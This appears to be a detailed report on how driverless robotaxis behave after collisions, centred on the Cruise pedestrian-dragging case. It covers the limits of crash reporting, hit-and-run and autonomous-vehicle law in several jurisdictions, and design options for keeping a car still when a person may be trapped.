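The crash in Zhuzhou, in central China, looks the most like Cruise's in photographs, but the published accounts do not establish that the two had the same cause. The car belonged to Hello, a bike-sharing company that had recently begun operating robotaxis. In *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, Zhou and Lin describe footage of the car stopped at a crosswalk while bystanders and police lifted it off a trapped person. Ngo (2025) reports in *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* that local authorities said the car had just passed a crosswalk when the accident happened.

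These descriptions are too vague to show whether the car moved again after its first stop. A person can end up underneath even if the car never moves again, because a braking car keeps traveling after it hits someone, as the Cruise car did before its first stop. Zhang reported in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* that operations had been suspended and the company was cooperating with investigators. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* attributes the suspension to the city.

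Two American crashes in July 2026 began like the one in San Francisco, with a human driver hitting someone near a robotaxi. In one, on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, a car struck a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* adds that two Waymo riders reported injuries, but it does not describe what the Waymo did afterward.

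The Miami Beach crash is more relevant to the hazard because it left a seriously injured person on the road near a robotaxi that may or may not have detected an impact. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, who fell to the ground, and the bicycle flew into the front of a stationary Waymo. Waymo's filing, which The Machine Record reproduces, ends with the cyclist being taken to a hospital with serious injuries. Waymo may well have kept the car still until help arrived, but the filing does not mention this.

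### What federal crash reports leave out

That filing is one of thousands that companies have submitted under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires them to report certain crashes. The reports are the largest public source on American robotaxi crashes, but NHTSA did not design the form to record what a car does after impact.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the 137 data fields in use until June 2025. Three of them cover the robotaxi's movement, its speed, and the other party's movement before the crash, but none covers movement afterward. The company can describe that only in the narrative, which is limited to 4,000 characters and is supposed to include post-crash details.

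The form has a box for contact with the bottom of the vehicle. Searching for pedestrian crashes with that box checked might identify some in which a person went under the car, but it would not show whether the car then moved.

NHTSA amended the order in 2025. The amended order requires companies to update a report of a serious crash when they receive materially new information about certain items. Those items include the narrative and the vehicle's movement before the crash, but movement after the crash is not a separate item. In Platform Aeronaut's copy of the Santa Monica report, for example, the entry for the car's movement is "Proceeding Straight", and no data field mentions its later move to the curb.

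Companies do not consistently use the narrative to fill this gap. Of seven full narratives from crashes between November 2025 and October 2026, only the one about the Scottsdale foot injury describes what the robotaxi did after the crash. The robotaxi remained stationary, which was part of how the injury happened, so Waymo could hardly have left it out. The Las Vegas and Miami Beach narratives go directly from the last impact to the damage and injuries.

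According to The Machine Record, an SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale in June 2026, and another pushed a Waymo backward into a Los Angeles streetlight that September. Its copy of the Los Angeles filing does not include whether the car could still drive. The Machine Record also lists an October collision in Atlanta, where a pickup's trailer struck a stationary Waymo with a passenger inside, and a September Tesla crash in Dallas. Tesla's narrative of the Dallas crash is only three sentences long. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders inside, and one of them reported seeking medical care.

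The seven reports were not chosen at random, so they cannot establish how often companies omit whether a car moved after a collision. They do show that a car may have moved even if its report doesn't mention it.

Companies can also have parts of the narrative redacted by marking the specific words and claiming that they are confidential business information. NHTSA withholds those words until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a redaction does not mean that the agency has agreed with the company. In Platform Aeronaut's copy of a Waymo report on a possible pedestrian collision in Los Angeles in November 2024, a passage near the beginning is redacted, and outsiders cannot tell what it covers. A company might well consider its software's response to a collision a trade secret, as Cruise apparently did.

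Consumer Reports (2026) supported continuing the reporting program but objected that companies can withhold potentially critical details, including the narrative.

The Los Angeles report also illustrates that a company can't report a collision it doesn't know about, a problem that more disclosure would not solve. Waymo learned of the possible contact, at about 4 mph, when someone later alleged it. The softest contacts are the hardest for a car to detect, and a car that misses one may drive on and leave its operator with nothing to report. The crash reports are therefore likely to be least complete for the contacts after which a robotaxi is most likely to keep moving.

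Some close calls would not count as crashes. Zoox had to report its May 2025 case because the scooter hit the robotaxi. If the rider had fallen beside the car instead, the same defect could have set it moving, but without contact there would ordinarily have been no crash to report.

### Why the known cases give no rate

Calculating how often robotaxis move dangerously after a collision requires a count of those movements and a count of the collisions in which they could have happened. The crash reports do not reliably provide the first count. They come closer to providing the second, because companies must report any crash that involves striking a vulnerable road user. But the same crash can appear in several reports, and the 2025 amendment changed which lesser crashes companies must report, so totals from before and after it are not directly comparable. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety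 records* lists 2,686 reports matched to robotaxi fleets, but that total is not a suitable denominator because it includes many kinds of crash.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that robotaxis hit 100 pedestrians and move afterward in 40 of those crashes, causing further injury in one. If the narratives mention only five of those movements, including the one that caused injury, a reader will conclude that 20 percent of movements cause further injury, when the true figure is 2.5 percent. A reader who instead assumes that the car stayed still whenever the narrative doesn't mention movement will conclude that robotaxis moved in only 5 of the 100 crashes.

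Distance driven is also hard to use, because NHTSA does not require companies to include fleet sizes or mileage in these reports. However, when NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, it wrote that they had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. If Waymo's cars caused no dragging injury in those 100 million miles, and if every such injury would have become public, the true rate is probably below one per 33 million miles. That would rule out the high end of Cruise's estimate for its own defect, one event per 10 million miles, but not the low end, one per 100 million. This limit would apply only to Waymo, and only if its software had stayed much the same throughout.

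If the form also required companies to state whether the car moved under its own power after first contact, how far it went, and who or what authorized the movement, researchers could count the safe pullovers as well as the harmful ones.

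## What does the law require after a crash when there is no driver?

Crash laws mostly assume a driver who can stop, get out and help. A robotaxi's software can stop the car, but the company has to find other ways to do most of the rest. Neither California nor Texas expressly requires a driverless car to stay still after a collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath it.

### A driver's duties, one by one

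California's main hit-and-run law, *Vehicle Code section 20001* (published by Public.Law), requires the driver of a vehicle in a crash that injures or kills someone else to stop immediately at the scene. Section 20003 requires the driver to give identifying information and reasonable assistance. According to the legal guide *California Hit and Run Car Accident Laws*, that assistance can include taking an injured person to a hospital or arranging the transport. If someone has died and no officer is at the scene, section 20004 requires the driver to report the crash to the police without delay. A driver who fails to stop can go to prison or pay a fine of up to $10,000.

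| Duty | Who can perform it for a robotaxi | What needs a person at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The software | Nothing |
| Stay | The software, or remote staff who hold the car still | Nothing |
| Identify the owner | A screen in the car, or remote staff over a voice link | Nothing |
| Find out who is hurt | Remote staff, as far as cameras and microphones allow | Looking under the car |
| Give aid | Remote staff, by calling an ambulance | First aid and freeing a trapped person |
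| Report | The company | Nothing |

A company can therefore do more of this remotely than one might expect. A remote assistant in another state who calls 911 has arranged for medical transport. But someone pinned and silent under a car, out of the cameras' view, still depends on a passer-by until rescuers arrive.

### Who is the driver in California?

Section 20001 applies to "the driver", but it is unclear who that is when a car drives itself. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose definitions also cover commercial robotaxis, defines a driver as a person in physical control of the car when it is not in autonomous mode. A robotaxi in autonomous mode has no driver under that definition. But the definition governs only the department's own regulations, so a court could interpret the criminal law differently.

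California's autonomous vehicle statute also defines an "operator". If nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is the person who causes the technology to engage, and in California's Vehicle Code a "person" can be a company. A prosecutor might argue that the operator has the driver's duties, but section 20001 does not use the word "operator".

Hit-and-run law would fit the October 2 crash poorly even if a human had been driving. In *People v. Martinez* (2017), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the state's highest court described the offense as "fleeing the scene of an injury accident". The Cruise car moved 20 feet and stayed at the scene. A human driver who pulled over by that distance to get out of traffic would ordinarily have met the duty to stop.

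Section 22106 of the Vehicle Code, an ordinary traffic rule, fits the dragging better. It prohibits starting a stopped vehicle until it can move with reasonable safety, which a car with a person underneath cannot do.

Since July 1, 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The legislature created these notices in a 2024 law, AB 1777, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out how they work. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car appeared to endanger someone.

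The notice is much weaker than a traffic ticket, although the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes it as a way to "cite" companies for moving violations. It carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*.

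### California's 2026 rules

The DMV's current regulations date from April 28, 2026. They require a company that wants to run a commercial robotaxi service to certify that its automated driving system (ADS) is designed to follow the Vehicle Code, except when departing from it is necessary to make people safer. The certification covers only the laws that apply to the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking and watching the road. That task plausibly includes stopping after a collision, but it does not include giving first aid.

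Other provisions cover some of the remaining duties. The car must be able to display or transfer its owner's details after a crash. The company must provide a phone line, and a voice link in the car, so that emergency officials can reach informed remote staff within 30 seconds. On October 2, these links could have helped only after the dragging had ended.

The deployment rules do not expressly require the car to stop after it detects a collision, or the company to call 911. The closest they come is in the safety case, the argument for the system's safety that each applicant must describe to the California DMV. One required element has the promising title "Post Crash Vehicle Response, Data Collection and Analysis". The description must include:

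- how the company will communicate about the incident, internally and externally
- how it will support passengers, other road users and others involved
- how it will collect and manage data about the crash

None of these covers whether the car moves. A company could describe all three thoroughly without disclosing that its cars pull over after some collisions with people.

The definition of a safety case is more useful here, because it requires evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The Cruise car's second movement may have done the last of these, so a reviewer would have good grounds to ask how an applicant prevents it, but the California DMV decides whether to ask. The department explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wants companies to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, without submitting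 all of it. It also chose not to prescribe a single safety standard, because none covers all of automated driving.

The rules on who may authorize movement are also incomplete. Remote assistants must be able to immobilize the car and to move it as an emergency official directs. During a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, they may not move it unless a police officer tells them to. The California DMV did not extend that prohibition to crash scenes, so until an official gives instructions, the software or a remote assistant apparently may decide to move the car, subject to general traffic laws.

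The data recorder requirement has a similar gap. The California DMV requires the recorder to preserve sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision but sets no minimum for the time afterward. A recorder that met only this minimum would have saved data from the approach to the pedestrian on October 2 but none from the dragging. The department can demand other records and video only if the company has kept them.

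### Texas assigns the duties to the car

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* makes an engaged ADS the vehicle's operator, including when judging whether the vehicle has obeyed traffic law. Any citation goes to the owner or, for a commercial service without human drivers, to the company that holds the state's authorization. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the Texas DMV's *Chapter 220* (2025).

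After a collision in Texas, the vehicle itself, someone acting for it or a human driver must comply with the state's crash laws. The earlier version of this rule, summarized in a Texas Legislature bill analysis, named only the vehicle and a human operator. The change clarifies that a remote assistant can call for help or give the owner's details on the car's behalf.

The crash laws are in Chapter 550 of the Transportation Code. Section 550.021 covers crashes that injured someone or are reasonably likely to have. The operator must stop immediately at the scene or as close to it as possible, determine whether a person is involved and needs aid, and remain there until the other duties are done, including giving information and reasonable assistance. The operator must also notify the authorities, according to *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support* from the US Department of Energy's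 Alternative Fuels Data Center.

The duty to determine whether someone needs aid is the closest either state comes to requiring a look under the car. A company that let its car drive off before anyone had checked would struggle to show that it had complied. But the legislature wrote the duty for a person who could walk around the vehicle, and it did not specify what a camera must be able to see. It also listed three parties who may perform the crash duties without saying which is at fault if none of them does. The citation rule probably settles who gets a ticket, but because a court can't imprison an ADS, the rule is less helpful for the serious crimes in Chapter 550.

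### Rules outside the United States

Article 31 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds much of Europe but not the United States, lists a driver's duties after a crash. The driver must stop as soon as possible without creating additional danger to traffic. If the crash has killed or seriously injured someone, the driver must also try to keep the scene unchanged, as far as traffic safety allows. If anyone is injured, the driver must notify the police and wait for them, unless the police give permission to leave or someone needs medical help.

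A 2022 amendment, Article 34 bis, allows countries to treat a qualifying ADS as meeting the convention's requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver. It does not reassign the duties in Article 31, so national law has to do that.

Germany's road traffic act divides the driver's duties between two parties. A technical supervisor, who must be human, can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. When the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition (MRC), the supervisor must immediately contact anyone inside and take the steps that road safety requires. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must arrange compliance with traffic rules that do not concern the driving itself. Germany's general traffic rules require everyone involved in a crash to stop immediately, move aside promptly if the damage is minor, find out what has happened and help the injured.

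The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is less specific and contains no express rule about stopping after a collision. It requires vehicles to be able to travel safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it. The Act leaves the details to later regulations, which the government planned to have in force in the second half of 2027.

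EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, has the most direct rule. After a traffic accident, the automated driving system (ADS) must aim to stop the vehicle and maneuver it into a minimal risk condition (MRC). The vehicle may not resume normal operation until the system's own checks or a human operator, on board or remote, confirms that it is in a safe operational state.

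This rule might not have prevented the October 2 dragging. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to reach an MRC at the side of the road. The EU regulation describes an MRC maneuver as one that ends at the safest possible place, and an ADS that had misinterpreted the crash could select the curb. The check is required only before the return to normal operation and covers only the vehicle's condition, so a car in perfect working order could pass it with a person underneath. The regulation's general duty to minimize risks to other road users would still apply, but it does not specifically require a check for a person before the maneuver begins.

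The newer UN rules on driverless systems also seem to be concerned with equipment, judging by the proposed exception for cars that have to move before anyone has checked their ADS. UN Regulation 157 is less relevant because it covers lane-keeping systems in cars with a driver ready to take over. It requires such a system to record any collision it detects, and the driver can carry out the other duties.

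| Rules | Must a driverless car stop after a detected collision? | Who may authorize it to move? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if the ordinary duty to stop applies; the 2026 deployment rules add no express requirement | Emergency officials can direct it; before they arrive, the rules name nobody |
| Texas | Yes; the law gives the vehicle the ordinary crash duties | The automated vehicle law names nobody |
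| Germany | Yes, under the general traffic rules | The technical supervisor can approve maneuvers |
| United Kingdom | The 2024 Act has no express rule | Left to regulations and licensing |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, and then it must reach an MRC | No approval needed to reach the MRC; the ADS or an operator confirms a return to normal operation |

### Stopping at the scene and clearing the road

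The law is also meant to keep crashed cars out of the way. California resolves the conflict between stopping and clearing the road according to whether anyone is hurt. After an injury, the driver must stop at the scene. If the crash damages only property, Section 20002 requires the driver to stop at the nearest place that will not impede traffic or endanger other motorists. The driver must still stop and identify themselves, as the City of Soledad explains to residents.

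A human driver can usually get out and look to find out which rule applies, but software has to estimate. Cruise's cars did this by rating how likely the impact was to have injured someone. Pulling over after an apparently minor collision fit a reasonable reading of section 20002. But that section did not apply on October 2, because the woman was badly hurt.

Texas has a similar conflict within a single section, which requires the operator to stop at or near the scene of an injury crash without obstructing traffic more than necessary. The word "necessary" allows a company to keep its car still in some cases, since blocking a lane while someone checks for a trapped person is surely necessary. The Vienna Convention's wording also allows this, unless stopping there creates a greater danger. The legal conflict is therefore fairly small once it is clear that someone may be hurt, but it is much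 harder to resolve when the software wrongly classifies the crash as injury-free.

California's other requirements mostly favor moving. Companies must describe how a car will stop safely when an ADS failure endangers people, including, as far as practicable, by moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes. They must also send the California DMV quarterly reports on cars that stop in a live lane and need a person to retrieve or drive them. According to the California State Assembly, these reports include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The rules don't require a similar count of cars that move after hitting someone, so a company that watches only the figures it has to report would learn more about the problems caused by staying still than about those caused by moving.

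### When the car does not know it hit someone

A driver who does not know that a crash occurred is not guilty of hit-and-run in California. In a case from the 1960s, the Supreme Court of California noted that earlier decisions had treated knowledge of the injury as an essential element of the crime. California courts do not require the driver to have been certain of the injury, only to have known that the crash was of a kind that would be expected to hurt someone.

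The law has not settled whose knowledge counts when a car drives itself. Software does not know things in the sense that criminal law requires, so a prosecutor would probably look to the company's people and records. Evidence of knowledge would have been easy to find for the October 2 crash, because the ADS had registered a collision and the remote assistants had a clip in which they could see and hear the bumps.

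Criminal law is harder to apply to a soft contact. If the software detects nothing and no employee sees the contact, as may have happened in Waymo's Los Angeles case, there may be no one with the knowledge that the offense requires. A company with a less sensitive collision detector could then be less exposed to a criminal charge, which is a poor incentive. Civil law partly offsets this incentive, because an injured person can sue over a defective or carelessly designed car without proving that anyone knew of the collision.

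Reporting rules have the same weakness because the reporting period starts only when the company receives notice of the crash. NHTSA's amended order then gives the company five days to report a serious crash. California now requires the same report, with its full content, and the California DMV will continue to apply the June 2025 version of the order if NHTSA rescinds it. California's data recorder may not reveal an unnoticed contact either, because a system that saves data only when it detects a collision could overwrite the evidence of one it missed.

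### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise did notice its collision, and most of its legal trouble came from what it left out when describing it. On October 3, 2023, its staff met with NHTSA, the DMV and several San Francisco agencies. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, including some who spoke to officials that day.

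Cruise's staff said they had planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen only part of the crash on video and had learned about the second movement from another agency. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

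Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging. Some evidence supports this. NHTSA received the full video within hours, and Cruise's staff discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transportation agencies the same day. However, Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the private message in which Cruise's deputy general counsel observed that no regulator had really noticed the car moving. Cruise gave journalists a video that ended just before the robotaxi hit the woman.

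A bad connection cannot explain why Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Those reports became the basis of a federal fine and a criminal charge.

### Penalties for the maneuver and for the omission

| Action | What it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension, October 24, 2023 | Both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation | Loss of the permits for driverless testing and deployment |
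| Recall, November 2023 | The maneuver | New collision software |
| NHTSA defect investigation, closed January 2025 | The cars' behavior around pedestrians and after collisions | Closed after the recall, without a fine |
| California Public Utilities Commission settlement, 2024 | The omission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA consent order, 2024 | The omission | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal settlement, 2024 | The omission | $500,000, with prosecution deferred |

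The DMV based its suspension on findings that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for the public, that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety, and that driverless testing posed an unreasonable risk. It would therefore have had stated grounds for the suspension even if Cruise had described the crash fully, although it might have responded less severely. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had already dealt with a series of incidents that August by having Cruise voluntarily halve its fleet.

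The utilities commission, which regulates passenger service, ordered Cruise in December 2023 to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. The resulting settlement and the two federal penalties brought Cruise's public fines to about $2.1 million. These fines were all for how Cruise had reported the crash, and no agency appears to have fined the company for driving forward with a person underneath. Cruise also settled privately with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, so compensating her probably cost it several times as much as the fines.

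The difference in the fines is understandable. The omission involved written reports, a clear legal duty and people who knew what the reports left out. The maneuver broke no rule written for driverless cars, and there was no obvious driver to punish under traffic law. But a company that studied only the fines could conclude that it just needed a better reporting process, when it also needed a safer collision response.

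California's new rules give the DMV more ways to act on each problem separately. The DMV can immediately suspend a permit if a company misrepresents safety information or if the service poses an "imminent hazard", which includes a substantial likelihood of making a severe injury worse. It can also do this for vehicles whose ADS is under an open federal recall. For lesser problems, it can reduce the fleet, the hours or the area of operation. The California State Assembly notes that under the previous rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and companies with a deployment permit did not have to send it crash reports.

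Texas would respond more slowly to a similar crash. If a vehicle is unsafe and has seriously injured someone or is likely to, the state must first give the company notice and a reasonable period to fix the problem. A suspension takes effect only after a final decision. Under state law, the motor vehicle department can suspend an authorization immediately only if the company has failed to keep its paperwork up to date.

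## When should the vehicle stay still, and what would make that reliable?

The law mostly lets the company decide whether a robotaxi stays where it stopped after a crash or clears the lane. After possible contact with a person on an ordinary city street, moving is nearly always more dangerous than staying still. There are exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing, which has to move.

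### The case for moving

A car stopped in a live lane can cause a second crash, delay an ambulance or keep its passengers close to a fire. By the summer of 2023, the delays had become a political problem for Cruise. Besides the emergency crews' complaints, Koopman describes a contentious public hearing before the state let robotaxi companies expand. He also cites a news report from that August about a long line of stopped Cruise cars in North Beach.

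The dates in Cruise's recall report give some reason to doubt Koopman's suggestion that this pressure led to the immediate pullover. The recall covers collision software produced from October 26, 2021 onward and lists every unit as defective, so the flawed response apparently existed well before the criticism peaked. Public pressure could still have discouraged Cruise from making its cars wait.

Pulling over is also least useful when it is most dangerous. If the car has seriously hurt someone who is now lying in the road, that person and the rescuers will block the lane even if the car moves.

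Fire is a better reason to move when another vehicle is burning next to the robotaxi than when the robotaxi itself is on fire. In a burning robotaxi, letting the passengers out does more good than driving. Fires after a collision seem to be rare. Vitet and Schebdat's General Motors study, *Safety Benefit Evaluation of Secondary Collision Mitigation Braking*, found too few fires after an initial impact in a German crash database to analyze.

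### Second collisions

In the General Motors study, 21.5 percent of 24,333 crashed cars had more than one impact, and those cars accounted for 53 percent of the deaths. Part of the difference is explained by speed, since faster crashes are both deadlier and more likely to lead to further impacts. But even among cars whose first impact fell within the same broad band of severity, there were 1.2 deaths per 100 cars when no significant impact followed and 7.9 when another impact in that band did.

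These figures mainly support stopping rather than pulling over, because the typical danger is a car that hits one thing and keeps rolling into another. With post-collision braking, the car brakes automatically when its crash sensors detect an impact severe enough to fire the airbags or tighten the seat belts, in case the driver is too stunned to do so.

The braking needed to prevent the next impact depends on the car's speed and the distance left. A car that leaves the first impact at 10 meters per second, with 10 meters to go, must slow at 5 meters per second squared, or about 0.5 g, to stop in time. Vitet and Schebdat made this calculation for 1,848 later collisions, rollovers and impacts with vulnerable road users. Braking at 0.3 g would have prevented 9 percent of them, 0.6 g 29 percent, and 1.0 g 55 percent. At 0.6 g, the cars would have avoided 64 of the 196 impacts with vulnerable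 road users.

The system in this study would not have reacted to the October 2 collision. The study assumes that the brakes trigger only if an impact changes the car's speed by at least 18 km/h (11 mph), and hitting the pedestrian probably changed the robotaxi's speed by less than 1 mph. The calculation also ends once the car has stopped, and it assumes a negligible risk that braking causes a different collision.

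Related research concentrates on the car and its occupants. *Effect of Impact-Triggered Automatic Braking in Multiple Impact Crashes*, by Togawa, Murakami and colleagues (2012), estimated the benefit of airbag-triggered braking from crashes that seriously injured people wearing seat belts. A thesis, *Post Impact Vehicle Path Control in Multiple Event Accidents*, concluded that the most useful aims after an impact are to reduce the car's kinetic energy and its sideways departure from its path. Braking can help with both. It slows the car, and *Optimized brake-based control of path lateral deviation for mitigation of secondary collisions*, by Yang, Gordon and colleagues, found that it also strongly influences where the car goes.

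Some researchers go further and have the car keep driving after a collision. Ghosh, Orlando and Chakrabarty (2026), in *Post-Collision Trajectory Restoration for a Single-track Ackermann Vehicle*, simulated a car hit from the side by another vehicle at 30 meters per second (67 mph). The car steers and adds power on a preset schedule, without braking, until it is back on its original line. The schedule lasts 11 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels 330 meters. This might save the occupants of a car knocked sideways on a highway, but the simulation includes no people outside the car, and the schedule does not react to anything the sensors detect.

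None of this research estimates the chance that someone will hit a robotaxi while it waits. *Research on Variable-Speed Brake Control in Multiple-Collision Automatic Braking* (Odate, Daido and Mizutani, 2015) has the closest figure. It puts crashes into a stopped vehicle at about 3 percent of all North American accidents, with a low rate of serious injury. Converting that share into a risk per minute would require knowing how many vehicles are stopped in traffic lanes and for how long.

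Highway studies of "secondary crashes" instead measure crashes in the traffic that builds up behind the first one. Their counts depend heavily on how they define a secondary crash. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (2026) describes one early method that counted crashes within 1 mile and 15 minutes of the first, and another, for Los Angeles freeways, that used 2 miles and 2 hours. The second window is sixteen times as large. Most of the crashes in it may not involve the first car, so moving that car would not necessarily have prevented them.

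### The case for staying

The main reason to stay still is that a person may be under the car or caught on it. An ordinary hatchback has perhaps 6 inches of clearance, less than the depth of an adult's chest, so someone underneath is likely to be pinned as well as hidden, and any movement would drag or crush them.

The software's understanding of the scene is also least reliable just after a crash. A person who was standing may now be lying in a blind spot, and the impact may have damaged a sensor. Koopman points out that damaged sensors could mislead remote staff too. If the car moves, it may drag someone, and that harm can't be undone. Waiting a minute gives people time to correct the software's errors, and the car can still pull over afterward.

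Staying put also preserves evidence, but this is a weaker reason and would not by itself justify leaving a car in a fast lane. People who saw photographs of a woman pinned beneath the Cruise car wrongly assumed that a single impact had put her there. Video can replace much of this evidence if someone watches it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in its report for Cruise, found that the full recording was available at 2:14 a.m., but staff did not post it to their crisis channel until 6:28 because they were waiting for the car's other recordings to download.

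### Comparing the two risks

A company can state the choice as an inequality. The car should move only if

*p* × *H*ₘ < *q* × *H*ₛ

where *p* is the chance that a person is in contact with the car, *H*ₘ is the harm of moving with someone there, *q* is the chance of a second crash while the car waits, and *H*ₛ is the harm of that crash. Strictly, *q* should include only crashes that moving would prevent, since someone can also hit a car parked at the curb.

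All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a robotaxi has brushed someone with its side, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the person is under the car or caught on it. Moving the car with someone there does 10 units of harm. The first person who can look underneath will arrive in ten minutes.

- On a city street, the chance of a second crash in those ten minutes is 1 in 1,000, and it does 1 unit of harm.
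- On an unlit highway, the chance is 1 in 50, and the crash does 10 units of harm.

The car could also wait 30 seconds for a remote assistant to check the cameras, then move only if nobody is visible. Suppose the assistant spots four out of five people in contact with the car.

| Choice | Expected harm on the city street | Expected harm on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Move at once | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stay for ten minutes | 0.001 | 0.2 |
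| Wait 30 seconds for a remote check, then move if nobody is visible | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the city, staying still is a hundred times safer than moving at once. It is also twenty times safer than moving after a remote check finds no one trapped, because the remote assistant misses one trapped person in five. On the highway, moving at once is better than staying, but doing the short check first is better than either.

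The chance that someone is in contact with the car is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose the engineers think it is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The average is then about 5 percent, five times the original estimate. On the highway, moving at once is better than staying only if the chance is below 2 percent, so staying is now the better of those two options, though the remote check is still better than both. In the city, moving at once is better than staying only if the chance is below 1 in 10,000. Even the lower estimate is ten times that, so the car should stay.

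An engineer who uses only a "typical" figure for a poorly understood risk will tend to move the car too often, because that figure leaves out the high estimate, which adds far more expected harm than the low one.

The harm from blocking the road belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality. In the city example, it would justify moving at once only if there were about a 1 in 100 chance of delaying an ambulance with consequences as bad as a dragging. That could happen, but an ambulance crew can ask for the lane when it needs it. A British proposal from April 2026 on UN guidance, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists "stop after collision" and "move out of way" among the instructions from officials that a driverless car should be able to follow. The manufacturer could meet this requirement by using remote staff or by letting the official drive the car.

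The company can also reduce the chance of a second crash without moving the car, by switching on the hazard lights, calling the police and routing its other cars around the scene.

### Holding still by default

The simplest safeguard is to keep the car still after any possible contact with a person. The software would put the car in Park and reject every command to drive until one of a few listed conditions is met, much as a factory machine stays off until someone resets it.

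There is good evidence that this rule would have prevented the dragging. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the system detected the collision and treated the unidentified object as it would have treated a pedestrian. A rule that depended only on those two facts would have kept the car where it was, even though the system misjudged the impact location and the map contained an error.

The rule fails if the car doesn't detect the contact. It can also fail if the software identifies only part of what the car hit, for example when a cyclist is caught between the robotaxi and a van and the software registers only the collision with the van.

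False alarms are the other weakness. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day with one false alarm per 1,000 miles (an invented rate), would stop needlessly 95 times a day, or about once every 15 minutes. If each car blocked a lane for ten minutes, the city would soon complain again, and the company would be tempted to weaken the rule. Remote staff could clear most of these alarms in under a minute if the video plainly showed that the car had hit a trash can.

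### Remembering a person who has vanished

A driving system can keep a record of each person near the car even after its sensors lose track of them. After a collision, the car would stay still until the system had accounted for everyone who had been close to it. Koopman recommends a measure of this kind to allow for people the software has stopped tracking.

On October 2, the car moved off only about two seconds after the software had last recognized the pedestrian. Keeping a record of her for a fixed time would be a poor solution, because if the record expired after ten seconds, the car would still have dragged her, only a little later.

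The record therefore has to last until the system sees the person again. On a busy corner, people constantly disappear into shops and behind parked vehicles, and a car that waited for all of them would never leave. Limiting the rule to people who were within a few feet of the car at the moment of a collision would help. Mistaken identity is a more dangerous problem. A bystander who runs over to help may appear where the software expects the missing person, and the system could match the two and let the car move. The record also can't help with someone the sensors never detected, such as a child crouching between parked cars.

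### Looking under and beside the car

Underbody cameras or short-range sensors could check directly for a person under the vehicle. No published test appears to show how well they would do this on a robotaxi. Mud could cover the cameras or sensors, and a plastic bag or a puddle could look like an obstruction.

A moderate rate of false alarms would be tolerable if the system consulted these sensors only after a possible contact. Suppose a car touches something once every 100,000 miles, and the underbody sensor then wrongly reports a person one time in ten. The car would wait needlessly once per million miles. If it also checked the sensor every time it set off from a traffic light, the same error rate would make the car useless as a taxi.

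Missing a person is worse than a false alarm, so the car must never treat a blocked sensor as a sign that the area is clear. The sensor could check that its view is unblocked by looking for a mark painted on the underside of the car, and the car would stay still if the sensor could not see the mark.

Koopman argues that recognizing the legs in the side-camera image would have been enough on October 2, so new hardware might not have been necessary. Ordinary driving produces few such images to train on, but a company could stage thousands with dummies. This method would still miss people whose limbs don't stick out from under the car.

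### Stopping on unexpected resistance

If the car has already begun to move, it can compare its motion with the power it applies. A person caught underneath makes the car accelerate less than expected or causes a wheel to slip.

The Cruise car stopped for roughly this reason, but only seven seconds after it had started moving. Even an immediate response to the first wheel slip, at two seconds, might not have helped the pedestrian much. If the car had accelerated steadily to its maximum of 7.7 mph in those two seconds, it would already have covered about 11 feet. Braking at 0.5 g would have taken another 4 feet, for a total of 15 feet instead of 20.

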